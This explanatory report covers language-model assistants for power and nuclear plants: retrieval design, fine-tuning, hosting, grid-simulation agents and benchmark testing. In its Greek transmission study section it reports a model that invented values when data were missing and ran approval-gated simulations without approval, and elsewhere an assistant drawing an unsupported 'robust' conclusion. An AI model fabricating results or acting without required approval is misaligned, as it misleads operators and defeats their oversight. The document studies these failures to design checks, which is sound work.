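| Test | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false (100 questions) | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Multiple choice (233 questions) | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| Open questions (143): factual and technical quality | 3.83 | 4.76 | 4.03 |
| Open questions (143): communication quality | 4.26 | 6.17 | 5.47 |

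The multiple-choice gains are substantial, but the open questions are closer to what a planner asks. On these, full fine-tuning improved communication quality twice as much as factual quality. LoRA clearly improved communication, but its factual gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. This is a safety concern because a reviewer may trust a well-written answer more even if it is no more accurate. The fully fine-tuned version gave the world's energy consumption in 2022 as 5.6 trillion terawatt-hours, about 30 million times too high.

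The comparison also has a low baseline. Chebbi and Kolade identify the starting model as plain Llama 3.1 8B, not the version Meta trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a tidy answer. They did not compare EnergyGPT with a larger or newer model, or with the original model plus retrieval.

In a second energy project, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues combined fine-tuning with retrieval on computers that need no internet connection. They presented the work, *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, at a conference in Texas in February 2026. They used LoRA to adapt a Llama model with 3 billion weights on a single workstation. The finished system ran offline, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had written its training questions and answers from photographed textbook pages. Sending textbook pages to an outside company's model is harmless,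 but sending confidential plant records would defeat the purpose of keeping the system offline.

The researchers tested the adapted model on the tenth of the question-and-answer pairs that they had kept out of training. Its perplexity was about 7.2, meaning that on average it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. A second score measured how close its answers were in meaning to the reference answers. Neither score measures whether an answer is true, and the test pairs came from the same textbook material as the training pairs. Given the output of a grid simulation, both models correctly reported 27.60 megawatts at one point in the network. The main difference was that the adapted model explained the results in a more professional style.

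Facts about a plant therefore belong in the document collection, where replacing revision 4 of a document with revision 5 takes one change to a record. Fine-tuning can familiarise a model with terms and styles of explanation, but nobody can make that replacement by editing the model's weights.

### Retrieval, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred tokens long, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. A real vector has hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the torque passage in revision 4 becomes (4, 3, 0), the one in revision 5 becomes (2, 2, 1), and a passage about painting the pump becomes (0, 3, 4).

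When the planner asks about the P-12 bolts, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, say (3, 4, 0). The software compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

This gives 0.96 for revision 4, 0.93 for revision 5 and 0.48 for the painting passage. The software ranks the passages, sometimes re-orders the best few with a slower, more thorough model, and passes the top ones to the language model, which writes an answer and cites the passages.

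Revision 4 ranks first, perhaps only because its wording is slightly closer to the planner's. If the language model receives that passage alone, it will probably answer 360 N·m, which is 20% too high, and cite a genuine manual. The similarity score measures closeness of meaning, not which revision is in force. The remedy is to use metadata to remove superseded documents before matching starts.

Metadata can also improve the matching itself. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists on ATLAS, a large particle-physics experiment at CERN. Adding metadata to the documents made the right one appear near the top of the results substantially more often, and fine-tuning the embedding model on the experiment's own material improved this further.

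Even with only revision 5 in the index, a badly split table can produce a wrong answer. The manual gives the torques like this:

| Thread | Dry bolts (N·m) | Lubricated bolts (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| M16 | 205 | 155 |
| M20 | 400 | 300 |

Suppose the splitting program puts a table's heading row at the end of one passage and the numbers at the start of the next. The P-12 casing has M20 bolts, so the language model receives "M20, 400, 300" with nothing to show which number is which. If it answers 400, the crew applies the dry value to lubricated bolts. For a given friction, a bolt's tension is proportional to the torque, so the bolts end up a third tighter than intended and may crush the soft gasket. The citation gives the correct page, so a planner who opens it will see the headings and can catch the mistake, but one who checks only the extracted passage can't. To prevent this, the developer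 can have the program keep tables whole or repeat the heading row in every piece.

Vectors can also blur exact codes, so that P-12 and P-21 look nearly the same. Keyword search, an older method, handles such codes well. *STELLA* (2026) tested search models on aerospace documents and found that many recent ones did worse than BM25, a long-established keyword formula. BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. Only one of the newer models clearly beat BM25. The paper concludes that practical systems should combine keywords and vectors.

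### The nuclear search models from Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge

FERMI, the retrieval engine in the NIVA assistant, has features of both methods. Each position in its vectors stands for one token in the vocabulary, and most positions are zero. For each token that a question and a passage share, the software multiplies the two weights, then adds up the products, so an engineer can see which terms produced a match. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the company began with retrieval because giving a language model the wrong content causes it to hallucinate.

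Atomic Canyon's *fermi-bert-1024*, the documentation for the underlying language model, states that the training used a subset of ADAMS, the NRC's complete records system. The company's claim of training on more than 53 million pages, which World Nuclear News repeats, roughly matches the size of the whole system rather than a subset. NRC text made up 30% of the training mix, and the rest came from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The training took ten hours on 128 processors of Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

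Atomic Canyon then trained the model to match questions with passages, using a general set of web-search questions. This step matters because training on a field's text does not by itself make a model good at retrieval, as *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) points out in its study of chemistry search.

Atomic Canyon reports its results as NDCG@10, a score that is higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. If a question has one right document, at rank *k*, the score is 1 / log₂(*k* + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. On nuclear questions, FERMI averaged 0.74 with passages of up to 512 tokens and 0.72 with passages of up to 1,024, while a general search model of the same type averaged 0.64. On general search tests, all three scored almost the same. The longer passages halve the number of vectors to store and should also split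 fewer tables.

The improvement is worthwhile, but Atomic Canyon wrote the nuclear test itself because no other existed. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Idaho National Laboratory to develop a public test, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). A plant would still need to test the search on its own records. *ChEmbed* (2025), which adapted a search model to chemistry papers, advises choosing a model based on the documents and task in question rather than a broad label such as "chemistry". The ATLAS developers similarly found that models adapted to published physics papers did not consistently beat their existing model on the experiment's internal documents.

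### Refusing when the sources are missing

A search engine always returns its best matches, however poor they are. If the collection has no manual for pump P-12, the software may give the language model the manual for a similar pump, and the model may answer with that pump's torque. The developer can tell the model to refuse when the passages do not contain the answer. The software can also block any answer when the best similarity score is below a threshold, or check each statement against the cited passage.

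Every threshold trades unsupported answers against wrong refusals. Suppose planners ask 1,000 questions, and the collection can answer 900 of them. With a low threshold, the assistant correctly refuses 70 of the 100 unanswerable questions and wrongly refuses 45 of the 900 answerable ones. With a high threshold, it correctly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 270. If planners spend ten minutes searching by hand after each wrong refusal, the high threshold adds 37.5 hours of searching and prevents 25 unsupported answers, or 1.5 hours per answer prevented. That time is well spent if the answer would have gone into a procedure for a safety valve, but excessive if planners mostly look up part numbers.

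No similarity threshold would have caught the superseded manual, because revision 4 scored 0.96. Contradictions between sources need a separate check. Slavchev and colleagues use similarity scores to filter out irrelevant passages and plan to add a check for contradictory ones. Chebbi and Kolade also leave refusal to future work. A plant therefore has to measure both kinds of refusal error itself, using a test that includes questions its collection cannot answer.

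### Is a model trained on the field safer?

Vendors often present specialisation as a safety feature. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. General models make mistakes with a field's terms and facts, and training on the field corrects them.
2. The specialised model is therefore more accurate than the general models a plant could use instead.
3. A more accurate model causes fewer harmful errors.
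4. The advantage lasts as long as the plant uses the assistant.

Training on a field often helps, as EnergyGPT's multiple-choice results show. In a stronger example from materials research, *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that adaptation raised the score of an open model with 35 billion weights from 36.7% to 55.4%. But training on a field can also make a model worse. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version chose the right definition of a medical term slightly less often (74.1% against 76.1%), though that difference could be chance. It was clearly worse at deciding whether a word was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%).

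A successful adaptation shows only that a model beats its own starting point, but a plant has to choose between the products available today, including general models, some of which will be newer. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal work, leading general models did better than most legal models, probably because most of the legal models were older. One legal model with 8 billion weights still outperformed several general ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions with images about scientific experiments. The four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and the 24 general ones 37.3%, although these averages depend heavily on which models were tested. In *FrontierMat*, the adapted materials model performed about as well as the best general model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.7%, and the gap between them was within the margin of error. A specialised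 model can therefore match the best general models, but a plant cannot assume that it will.

Users also need some sign of when to doubt an answer, so accuracy is only part of safety. Keng and Sun found that the medical model was overconfident. Among the jargon questions that only one of the two models got right, the medical model was wrong on 368, and in 367 of those it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. When it was wrong, the average gap between its scores for the two options corresponded to a probability of about 95% for the wrong answer, compared with about 84% when the general model was wrong. A plant that sends only low-confidence answers to an expert would miss more of the specialised model's errors. This result comes from one pair of small models in medicine, so it doesn't show that specialised models are usually overconfident, but it is a good reason to test confidence as well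 as accuracy.

Any advantage from fine-tuning may also be short-lived, because a fine-tuned model stays tied to the model it started from while suppliers keep releasing better general ones. To keep up, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model, and the plant then has to test the new assistant.

The argument therefore fails as a general rule, though parts of it hold in particular cases. Specialising is easier to justify for search, because FERMI and the ATLAS assistant both performed better on documents from their fields, and a user can open a result to check that it is the right one. For the model that writes the answer, a current general model with good retrieval is the sensible starting point. A specialised model should replace it only if it makes fewer serious errors on the plant's own questions when both use the same documents.

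### On-site or in the cloud

A plant can run the assistant on its own computers or send questions to a supplier's data centre. Plant records may contain security-sensitive details or fall under export controls, and the Texas researchers argue that leaked grid data could put the public at risk. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon installed its system on site at Diablo Canyon to keep the data isolated. Keeping only the document collection on site gives limited protection, because the software still sends the retrieved passages, which may contain the sensitive details, to the cloud with each question.

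On-site hosting also keeps the assistant working when a storm cuts the plant's internet connection, and it prevents a supplier from replacing the model without notice, so the test results continue to apply. In return, the plant has to buy the hardware, install security updates and control access itself. Chebbi and Kolade tried both arrangements. On site, they had to build their own software for access keys, usage limits and logs, work that Microsoft's services mostly handled in the cloud.

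Hardware also limits the size of the model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, and one with 70 billion needs 140. The Texas researchers ran a 70-billion model on two high-end processors, but a plant with one ordinary workstation would need a much smaller one. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter but may reduce accuracy. EnergyGPT's cloud version was compressed this way, but all its published scores come from the uncompressed on-site version, so a plant that installs a compressed model has to test that version.

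*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost with a smaller model. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the researchers tested nine general models, without retrieval, on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which a plant can download and run itself, scored 79.2%, about the same as the cloud model GPT-5.4 (78.9%). Llama 3 8B scored 62.4%. Mistral 7B scored 35.5%, but it did worse than chance on the yes-or-no questions, so it may also have failed to follow the required answer format.

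A plant that can afford the hardware for a large open model may therefore get nearly the same textbook knowledge as it would from a cloud model. The gap can be wider on harder problems and against newer cloud models. In *FrontierMat*, GPT-6 Astra led the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro by about six percentage points and GLM-5.3 by about nine. The adapted 35-billion-parameter model closed that gap, so fine-tuning may be most useful to plants that have to keep everything on site.

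A smaller model may be good enough for a search assistant, because it has to find the answer in a passage rather than recall it. The Texas model with 3 billion weights read the right number from a simulation's output even before fine-tuning, although that was an easy case. Small models fall furthest behind when they have to calculate. On the numerical questions, Yuchi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.1% for gpt-oss-120B, 47.1% for Llama 3 8B and 3.1% for Mistral 7B. They accepted any answer within 15% of the correct one, so 340 N·m would count as correct for the P-12 bolts. A plant that hosts a small model has particular reason to use other software for the arithmetic.

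## Leaving calculation to engineering software

An assistant can hand over engineering analyses as well as simple arithmetic. In one widely studied design, the language model interprets the user's request and chooses an analysis from an approved list, established engineering software computes the result, and a qualified person decides what to do about it. *Beyond Black Boxes AI Agents That Program the Tools of Grid Planning* (2026), a presentation on the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's website, describes a similar division of work in grid planning, where existing analysis tools "do the math" and the AI does "the routine busywork". Most of the evidence comes from electricity grids, where researchers can compare their answers on shared test networks.

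### Where a number can come from

Retrieval can find text that someone has already written, such as the torque for pump P-12 in a manual. But a grid engineer might ask what will happen to the voltages this evening if a particular line trips, meaning that it disconnects automatically. No document contains the answer, because it depends on the evening's load, the power stations running and the lines already out of service. At best, retrieval could find a study of a similar evening.

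The model could also work out the answer itself. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) put 200 power-system questions to ten language models working alone, which answered 39.35% correctly. They did particularly badly at numerical analysis, tracing network connections and checking limits, all of which a line-outage question requires. The questions target known kinds of failure, so the models might do better on an ordinary mix of questions. Some researchers still rely on the model for the result. PowerGraph-LLM, a system listed in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), uses a fine-tuned model to predict the best settings for a grid's generators without a solver.

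A model can avoid arithmetic errors by writing and running a program, but the program may solve the wrong equations. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that someone must check generated code against the intended equations, and must repeat the check for every question if the model writes a new program each time. Engineers can do most of that checking in advance if the model uses an approved tool instead. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), the model can use PSS®E, a commercial grid simulator, only through a defined set of functions, and it cannot access the computer's files. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to other software.

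### From eGridGPT to working prototypes

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes what it calls the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. The assistant, under development at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, would read procedures, identify possible actions and test them on a digital twin before recommending one. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular installation that takes in measurements from the real one. The operator would make the final decision, because the assistant is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

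The report's only experiment was preliminary. It used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to match equipment names in the control room's real-time network model with the names planners used for the same equipment. A simulation based on the matched records closely followed the control room's estimate of a real event. The experiment tested record-keeping rather than operating decisions, though simulating an operator's request does require identifying which line the operator means.

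Working prototypes followed in 2025. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), built at Argonne National Laboratory, sends calculations to pandapower, an open-source grid simulator. *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) uses the same simulator and groups its functions by type, such as power flow, short circuits and line outages. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to plan the work, pick a function for each step and check whether the step is complete.

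Wen and Chen asked X-GridAgent 11 questions 30 times each, and it succeeded every time. Repeats of one question are not independent trials, so this result is closer to 11 independent successes than to 330. It supports only the claim that X-GridAgent's failure rate on new questions is below about 24%.

### Following one line outage

Both prototypes analysed what would happen if line 171 tripped on a standard test network of 118 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Engineers use contingency analysis to calculate the state of a grid after it loses a piece of equipment. Grid operators generally plan so that the loss of any single element leaves the rest within limits, a rule known as N-1.

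In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) show how an assistant at RTE, the French transmission operator, would plan a study from a user's question. The model first turns the question into a structured request that names the network, the type of analysis and the power line. The user approves the plan before the calculations start. Picault and Goubet also want the available tools to depend on the user's role, so that someone in grid operations could not open the planners' tools for changing the network's structure.

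Ordinary software should then confirm that the tool is on the approved list, that line 171 exists and is in service, and that the load and generation data cover the requested hour. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes software that reports a missing measurement as missing. Treating it as zero could drop a city's load from the calculation and make the voltages look healthier than they are.

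Next, the simulator solves the power flow. At every bus *i*, the power that generators and loads inject must match the power that leaves along the lines:

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ cos *θ*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ sin *θ*ᵢⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the power injected at bus *i*, *V* is voltage, *θ*ᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses *i* and *j*, and *G* and *B* describe the electrical properties of the network. A similar equation covers reactive power, which does no net work but strongly affects voltage. For the 118-bus network, this gives 181 equations with 181 unknown voltages and angles. The solver starts from a guess, calculates how far each bus is from balance, adjusts all the unknowns and repeats until the largest imbalance is within a set limit. In GridMind, that limit is 10⁻⁴ in the network's own units, or 0.01 megawatts on the usual scale. To simulate the outage, the software removes line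 171 from *G* and *B* and solves again.

The prototypes X-GridAgent and GridMind both reported that bus 117 had the lowest voltage, 0.929 per unit (92.9% of nominal). On a 138-kilovolt network, that would be 128.2 kilovolts. X-GridAgent found one bus outside its limits and GridMind found three with low voltage, because they used different lower limits.

| Bus | Voltage after the outage (per unit) | Lower limit of 0.94 (X-GridAgent) | Lower limit of 0.95 (GridMind) |
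|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0.929 | Too low | Too low |
| 75 | 0.943 | Acceptable | Too low |
| 52 | 0.946 | Acceptable | Too low |

Neither system made a calculation error. The limit is an input like any other, so a useful answer states it next to the voltage.

The test network is a fixed snapshot, but voltages on a real grid change, so each reported voltage also needs a time. Mylonas and colleagues' software labels each result with its variable, value, unit, time and the tool that produced it. The model may refer to a result only by a code such as F1, and the software inserts the value. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. GridMind also stores its results in labelled fields, but relies partly on telling the model never to fabricate solver outputs.

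Finally, an engineer decides whether a voltage of 0.929 is acceptable briefly or requires action. GridMind suggested raising the voltage settings of nearby generators and switching in capacitors, which support voltage. Because the language model wrote these suggestions, the engineer should test each one in the simulator before relying on it.

### The errors that remain

If software inserts every number, the model can no longer invent or miscalculate a voltage, but it can still choose the wrong analysis or stop too soon. Jin and colleagues asked six models to find the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network. Five models reported a maximum overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini chose a slightly different set of lines and reported 165%. All six used the same solver, and a complete search of the network would find only one maximum, so at least one figure is wrong. Jin and colleagues suggest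 that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed, but they do not confirm it. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a test of such systems, also found that they differ in whether they stop prematurely.

The model may also analyse the wrong line. GridMind's critical lines include a line 0, so its software counts from zero and line 171 is the 172nd on the list. An engineer whose diagram counts from 1 would mean the 171st. The paper also gives the same network 175 lines and 11 transformers in one place but 173 lines and 13 transformers in another. Both add up to 186, so two elements probably changed category, which could shift the numbering of others. An engineer is more likely to notice a mix-up if the tool names the substations at both ends of the line.

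A correct request can produce a wrong answer if the network model is outdated. Suppose a crew took a neighbouring line out of service at 07:00, but the assistant uses the 06:00 network. The software calculates the loss of line 171 alone, when the real grid would be without both lines. The result of 0.929 is correct for the 06:00 network but not for the current one. An earlier "what if" can cause the same problem if the assistant keeps the change and nobody reverses it. GridMind logs such changes. The PSS®E system can compare simulated responses with measured ones, which can reveal that a model no longer matches the real equipment.

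Even a correct number can come with a misleading explanation. In one of GridMind's published examples, the system reported that no outage would overload a line and described the network's thermal margins as "robust". The highest line loading was below 5%, on a network carrying 4,242 megawatts. Loadings that low suggest that the file contained very large placeholder ratings instead of real ones, which would make an overload almost impossible. The paper's comparison of six models reported overloads of at least 137% on the same network.

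In the same answer, the assistant reported total generation as 373.61 megawatts below the load. It advised the user to investigate but still drew its conclusion about the margins. The log shows 53 generators and the paper's list of test networks shows 54, so the total may have left one out. Even if every number in an answer can be traced to stored software output, the numbers might not support the conclusion.

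It is also a mistake to conclude from a failed calculation that the grid cannot supply the load. When Wen and Chen asked X-GridAgent to double all the loads on a 39-bus network, the optimisation did not converge, and the system correctly said that no reliable costs were available. As *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* explains, the procedure may have failed because of a unit error, missing data or inconsistent network records. The paper recommends keeping the input data, software versions and exact commands with each result. RTE's tools can export a study as a standalone program, which would let a reviewer repeat the calculation without the language model.

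### The Greek transmission study

Mylonas and colleagues measured some of these errors on a 35-bus, 46-line digital twin of the Greek transmission network. Three of their assistant's nine approved tools, including the line-outage simulation, run only after an operator approves the exact settings, and an unused approval request expires after five minutes.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks and ran each five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights. The model chose correctly in 96.5% of the 310 runs that called for a particular analysis or data source. It completed the task in 93.7% of all 590 runs, including those where the correct response was to reject the request or report missing data. Every number in the reported results came from the software or the request's settings.

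The 11 wrong choices show that a traceable number can still be the wrong one. In five, the model picked a similar data source, for example solar output instead of wind. In another five it used the neighbouring day or hour, and once it fetched the wrong number of notifications. All 11 answers contained genuine, correctly labelled values, so an operator who reads the label can see that a value is for solar power instead of wind. At this error rate, operators who ask 30 questions in a shift would get about one wrong reading.

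In three other runs, the user asked to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The software held each proposal for approval, but in these tests a program acting as the operator approved them automatically. The study therefore does not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line.

The researchers also ran the tasks three times with the protective software removed, and three times with fixed rules in place of the model.

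| Result over three repetitions | Model with checks | Same model without checks | Fixed rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool and settings (186 ordinary runs) | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Task completed (same runs) | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Answers whose numbers all had support from the software | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) | 199 of 199 |
| Runs that needed approval but went ahead without it | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

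Without the checks, the model chose the tool almost as well as it did with them, but it often failed to report the result faithfully. When data were missing, it made up values in all 30 runs. Compared with fixed rules, the model interpreted more of the requests correctly and could combine several steps.

The 39.2% counts only answers in which every number had support, so a single unsupported figure fails the whole answer. For that test, the researchers removed several protections at once and told the model to write numbers directly. When they removed only the summaries of results and the final check on numbers, 93.2% of answers to the numerical tasks still had full support. They ran the unprotected version only with this fairly small model, and a stronger one might invent fewer values. With the checks in place, three other models completed between 89.8% and 92.4% of the tasks, and the software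 still backed every number in their results.

This test was run on a benchmark, not in an operating control room. The system's developers wrote the tasks, many of which shared the same wording, and used the same model they had built the system with. They plan a later study with operators, which will also examine whether people notice when a reading comes from the wrong source.

The twin is also approximate. It divides the measured national load equally among 20 points, so if Greece were using 6,000 megawatts, each point would get 300, whether it represented part of Athens or a rural district. A voltage calculated this way can have the right unit, time and source and still differ considerably from the voltage at the real substation.

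### Digital twins for reactors

Nuclear researchers use the same division of labour for simulations away from the plant. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes two tools by the researcher Ndum. AutoFLUKA runs an established radiation-simulation program, and AutoSAM runs software that models heat and coolant flow. His latest framework, AROMA-GPT, is intended to supervise and control advanced reactors, which would put it on the top rung of the ladder. Mylonas and colleagues report that when language models acting as operators of a simulated nuclear plant were red-teamed, added guardrails helped some models more than others.

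*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that only advises. Software gives OpenAI's GPT-4o live sensor readings from an experimental rig and predictions from the rig's digital twin. The model compares actual with expected behaviour and recommends actions to the operator. In the paper's tests, it consistently recommended gradual changes and close monitoring over reaching the target quickly.

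The model has more to judge here than in the Greek system. Suppose the twin predicts a coolant temperature of 62 °C and the sensor reads 65 °C. The gap could come from a faulty sensor, an inaccurate twin or a real loss of cooling, and the model could write a convincing explanation for any of them. Engineers can move part of that judgement into ordinary software by measuring the twin's normal error and setting an alarm threshold above it. They would also need to test the preference for gradual changes on real faults, because the safe response to a loss of cooling may be an immediate shutdown.

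## Testing before use

A plant can test the language model alone, the complete assistant (including its instructions, documents and other software), or people using the assistant in their jobs, and each test supports a different claim.

| Test | Example | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 textbook questions about pumps | The model knows enough about pumps to be worth building on | Whether the search finds the right manual |
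| Complete assistant | 500 questions from real planners, with the plant's own documents and settings | The assistant answers such questions correctly at a known rate | Whether planners notice the wrong answers |
| People with the assistant | 20 planners prepare work packages, some with the assistant and some without | Work packages are no worse with the assistant | Whether this holds for other staff and tasks |

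A good result in one row does not guarantee a good result in the next. For example, a more accurate assistant can lead to worse work. Suppose one assistant gives 10 wrong answers in every 100 and planners catch eight, so two reach the work packages. Another gives only five wrong answers in every 100 but writes so convincingly that planners catch two, so three reach the work packages.

### The EPRI benchmark

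Much of the published evidence covers the model alone and comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and scoring rules for comparing models. EPRI (2025) released its first benchmark results for the electricity industry in December 2025. Ninety-four power-sector experts produced more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that included EPRI's own reports.

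The benchmark has three phases. Models first answer multiple-choice questions from what they learned in training, then answer the same questions with web search. In the third phase, they write short answers to open-ended questions. Each model completes each phase three times, and EPRI reports confidence intervals with the scores. According to EPRI Journal (2026), software grades the answers, and experts can review higher-stakes questions and unusual cases.

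EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November, names the nine models in the first phase and gives dates for most versions:

| Model | Developer | Version date (2025) | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 86% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | not given | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | 83% |
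| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 14 May | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | not given | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | not given | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | not given | 76% |

The 83–86% in EPRI's announcement is the range for the top five models. The slides also give scores for four models across all three phases. These scores differ slightly from the first set because EPRI counted medium questions twice and hard ones three times.

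| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 |

The average drop is 26.5 points, which EPRI rounds to 27. Of the four models, Grok 4 scored highest on multiple choice and lowest on open questions, so a utility that chose by multiple-choice score would have picked the weakest model for answering an engineer's typed question.

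EPRI reports that the top models scored only 46–71% on expert-level questions. Behr (2025) reports in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that GPT-5 scored 63% on the hardest open-ended questions and that the other models, including a fifth, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, scored 46–59%. In its announcement, EPRI does not identify the model that scored 71%.

Average scores can also hide weak areas. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) presents preliminary EPRI results for seven grid topics, with average scores between 77% and 90%. In outage coordination, which means planning when to take equipment out of service, models averaged 96% on easy questions but 52% on hard ones.

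EPRI has since turned the benchmark into a website that it updates as it tests new models. *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* lists the next phase as pilots with utilities, which are meant to measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations. The evidence would then cover people at work as well as models. The 2025 scores are already dated as a guide to which model to buy, but the effect of the question format is still a useful warning.

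### Why the question format matters

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so a model that cannot reliably give a bolt torque unaided may still select 300 N·m from four options by recognising it or ruling out the implausible ones.

Guessing explains part of the gap. Suppose every question has four options and a model answers 84% of the questions correctly without guessing. If it guesses at random on the rest, it scores 0.84 + 0.16/4 = 88%. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it needs to answer only 76% correctly without guessing to get the same score. Under these assumptions, guessing accounts for 4 to 12 of the 26.5 points.

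Open questions also require the model to decide what belongs in the answer. If an engineer asks how to isolate pump P-12, the model has to name both valves, and naming only one is a dangerous error. In a multiple-choice test, one of the options would list both. A written answer can also fail in more ways, such as by adding a false statement to a correct one, and the score depends on how strictly the grader treats partly correct answers.

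Part of the drop may come from the choice of questions. EPRI's announcement describes the open-ended items as the same questions in a new form, but EPRI Journal says EPRI converted only a subset. If that subset was harder than the full set, the scores would have fallen somewhat even without the change of format.

### What web search added

Web search raised the four models' multiple-choice scores by zero to four points. EPRI's announcement gives the gain as 2–4%. The models already scored 84–88% without search, which left little room for improvement. The effect of search on open-ended questions would be more informative, but the slides give those scores only with search.

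A small average gain can also conceal new errors. Suppose search corrects 40 answers in a test of 1,000 questions but makes 30 correct answers wrong. The score rises by one percentage point, but the 30 new errors may cite a web page that makes them more convincing. EPRI Journal therefore advises utilities to test the quality of retrieval separately. The result is also weak evidence of how an assistant would perform if it searched only a plant's controlled documents, because both the sources and the search software are different.

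### Sampling error

Any test uses a limited number of questions, so its score is an estimate. If an assistant gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 90% correct on 300 questions, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The test is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 86.6% and 93.4% on questions of the same kind. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If only 30 of the 300 questions concern outage work, the margin for that group is nearly 11 points. (The formula breaks down when there are no errors at all, where the 3/*n* bound applies instead.)

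Running a model several times on the same questions shows how much its score varies between runs, but not how much it would vary with different questions. Yuchi and colleagues ran each model three times on their nuclear engineering questions. Llama 3 8B scored 71.7% on the 750 yes-or-no questions every time, so its reported standard error was zero. With a different 750 questions of the same kind, its score could easily change by up to about three points.

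### Grading by experts

Someone also has to decide which answers are right. Strahonja and Oreški (2026), in *Methods and Instruments for Determining the Reliability for LLM and RAG Systems*, call human evaluation the gold standard but note that graders need to be calibrated and checked for how well they agree.

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading. Suppose two engineers each grade the same 100 answers and each marks 90 as correct. They both accept 85 answers and both reject five, so they agree on 90%. But if each had handed out 90 passes at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

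κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Of the 15 answers that at least one engineer rejected, both rejected only five. A plant that wants to count errors needs better agreement than this.

Low agreement between graders often comes from a vague marking guide. One engineer may accept "close the suction valve" while the other expects the answer to include closing the discharge valve too. The subject-matter experts should settle such points before grading starts, grade separately, and refer disagreements to a third expert. Graders should also not know which assistant wrote each answer, in case they favour one.

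### Grading by another model

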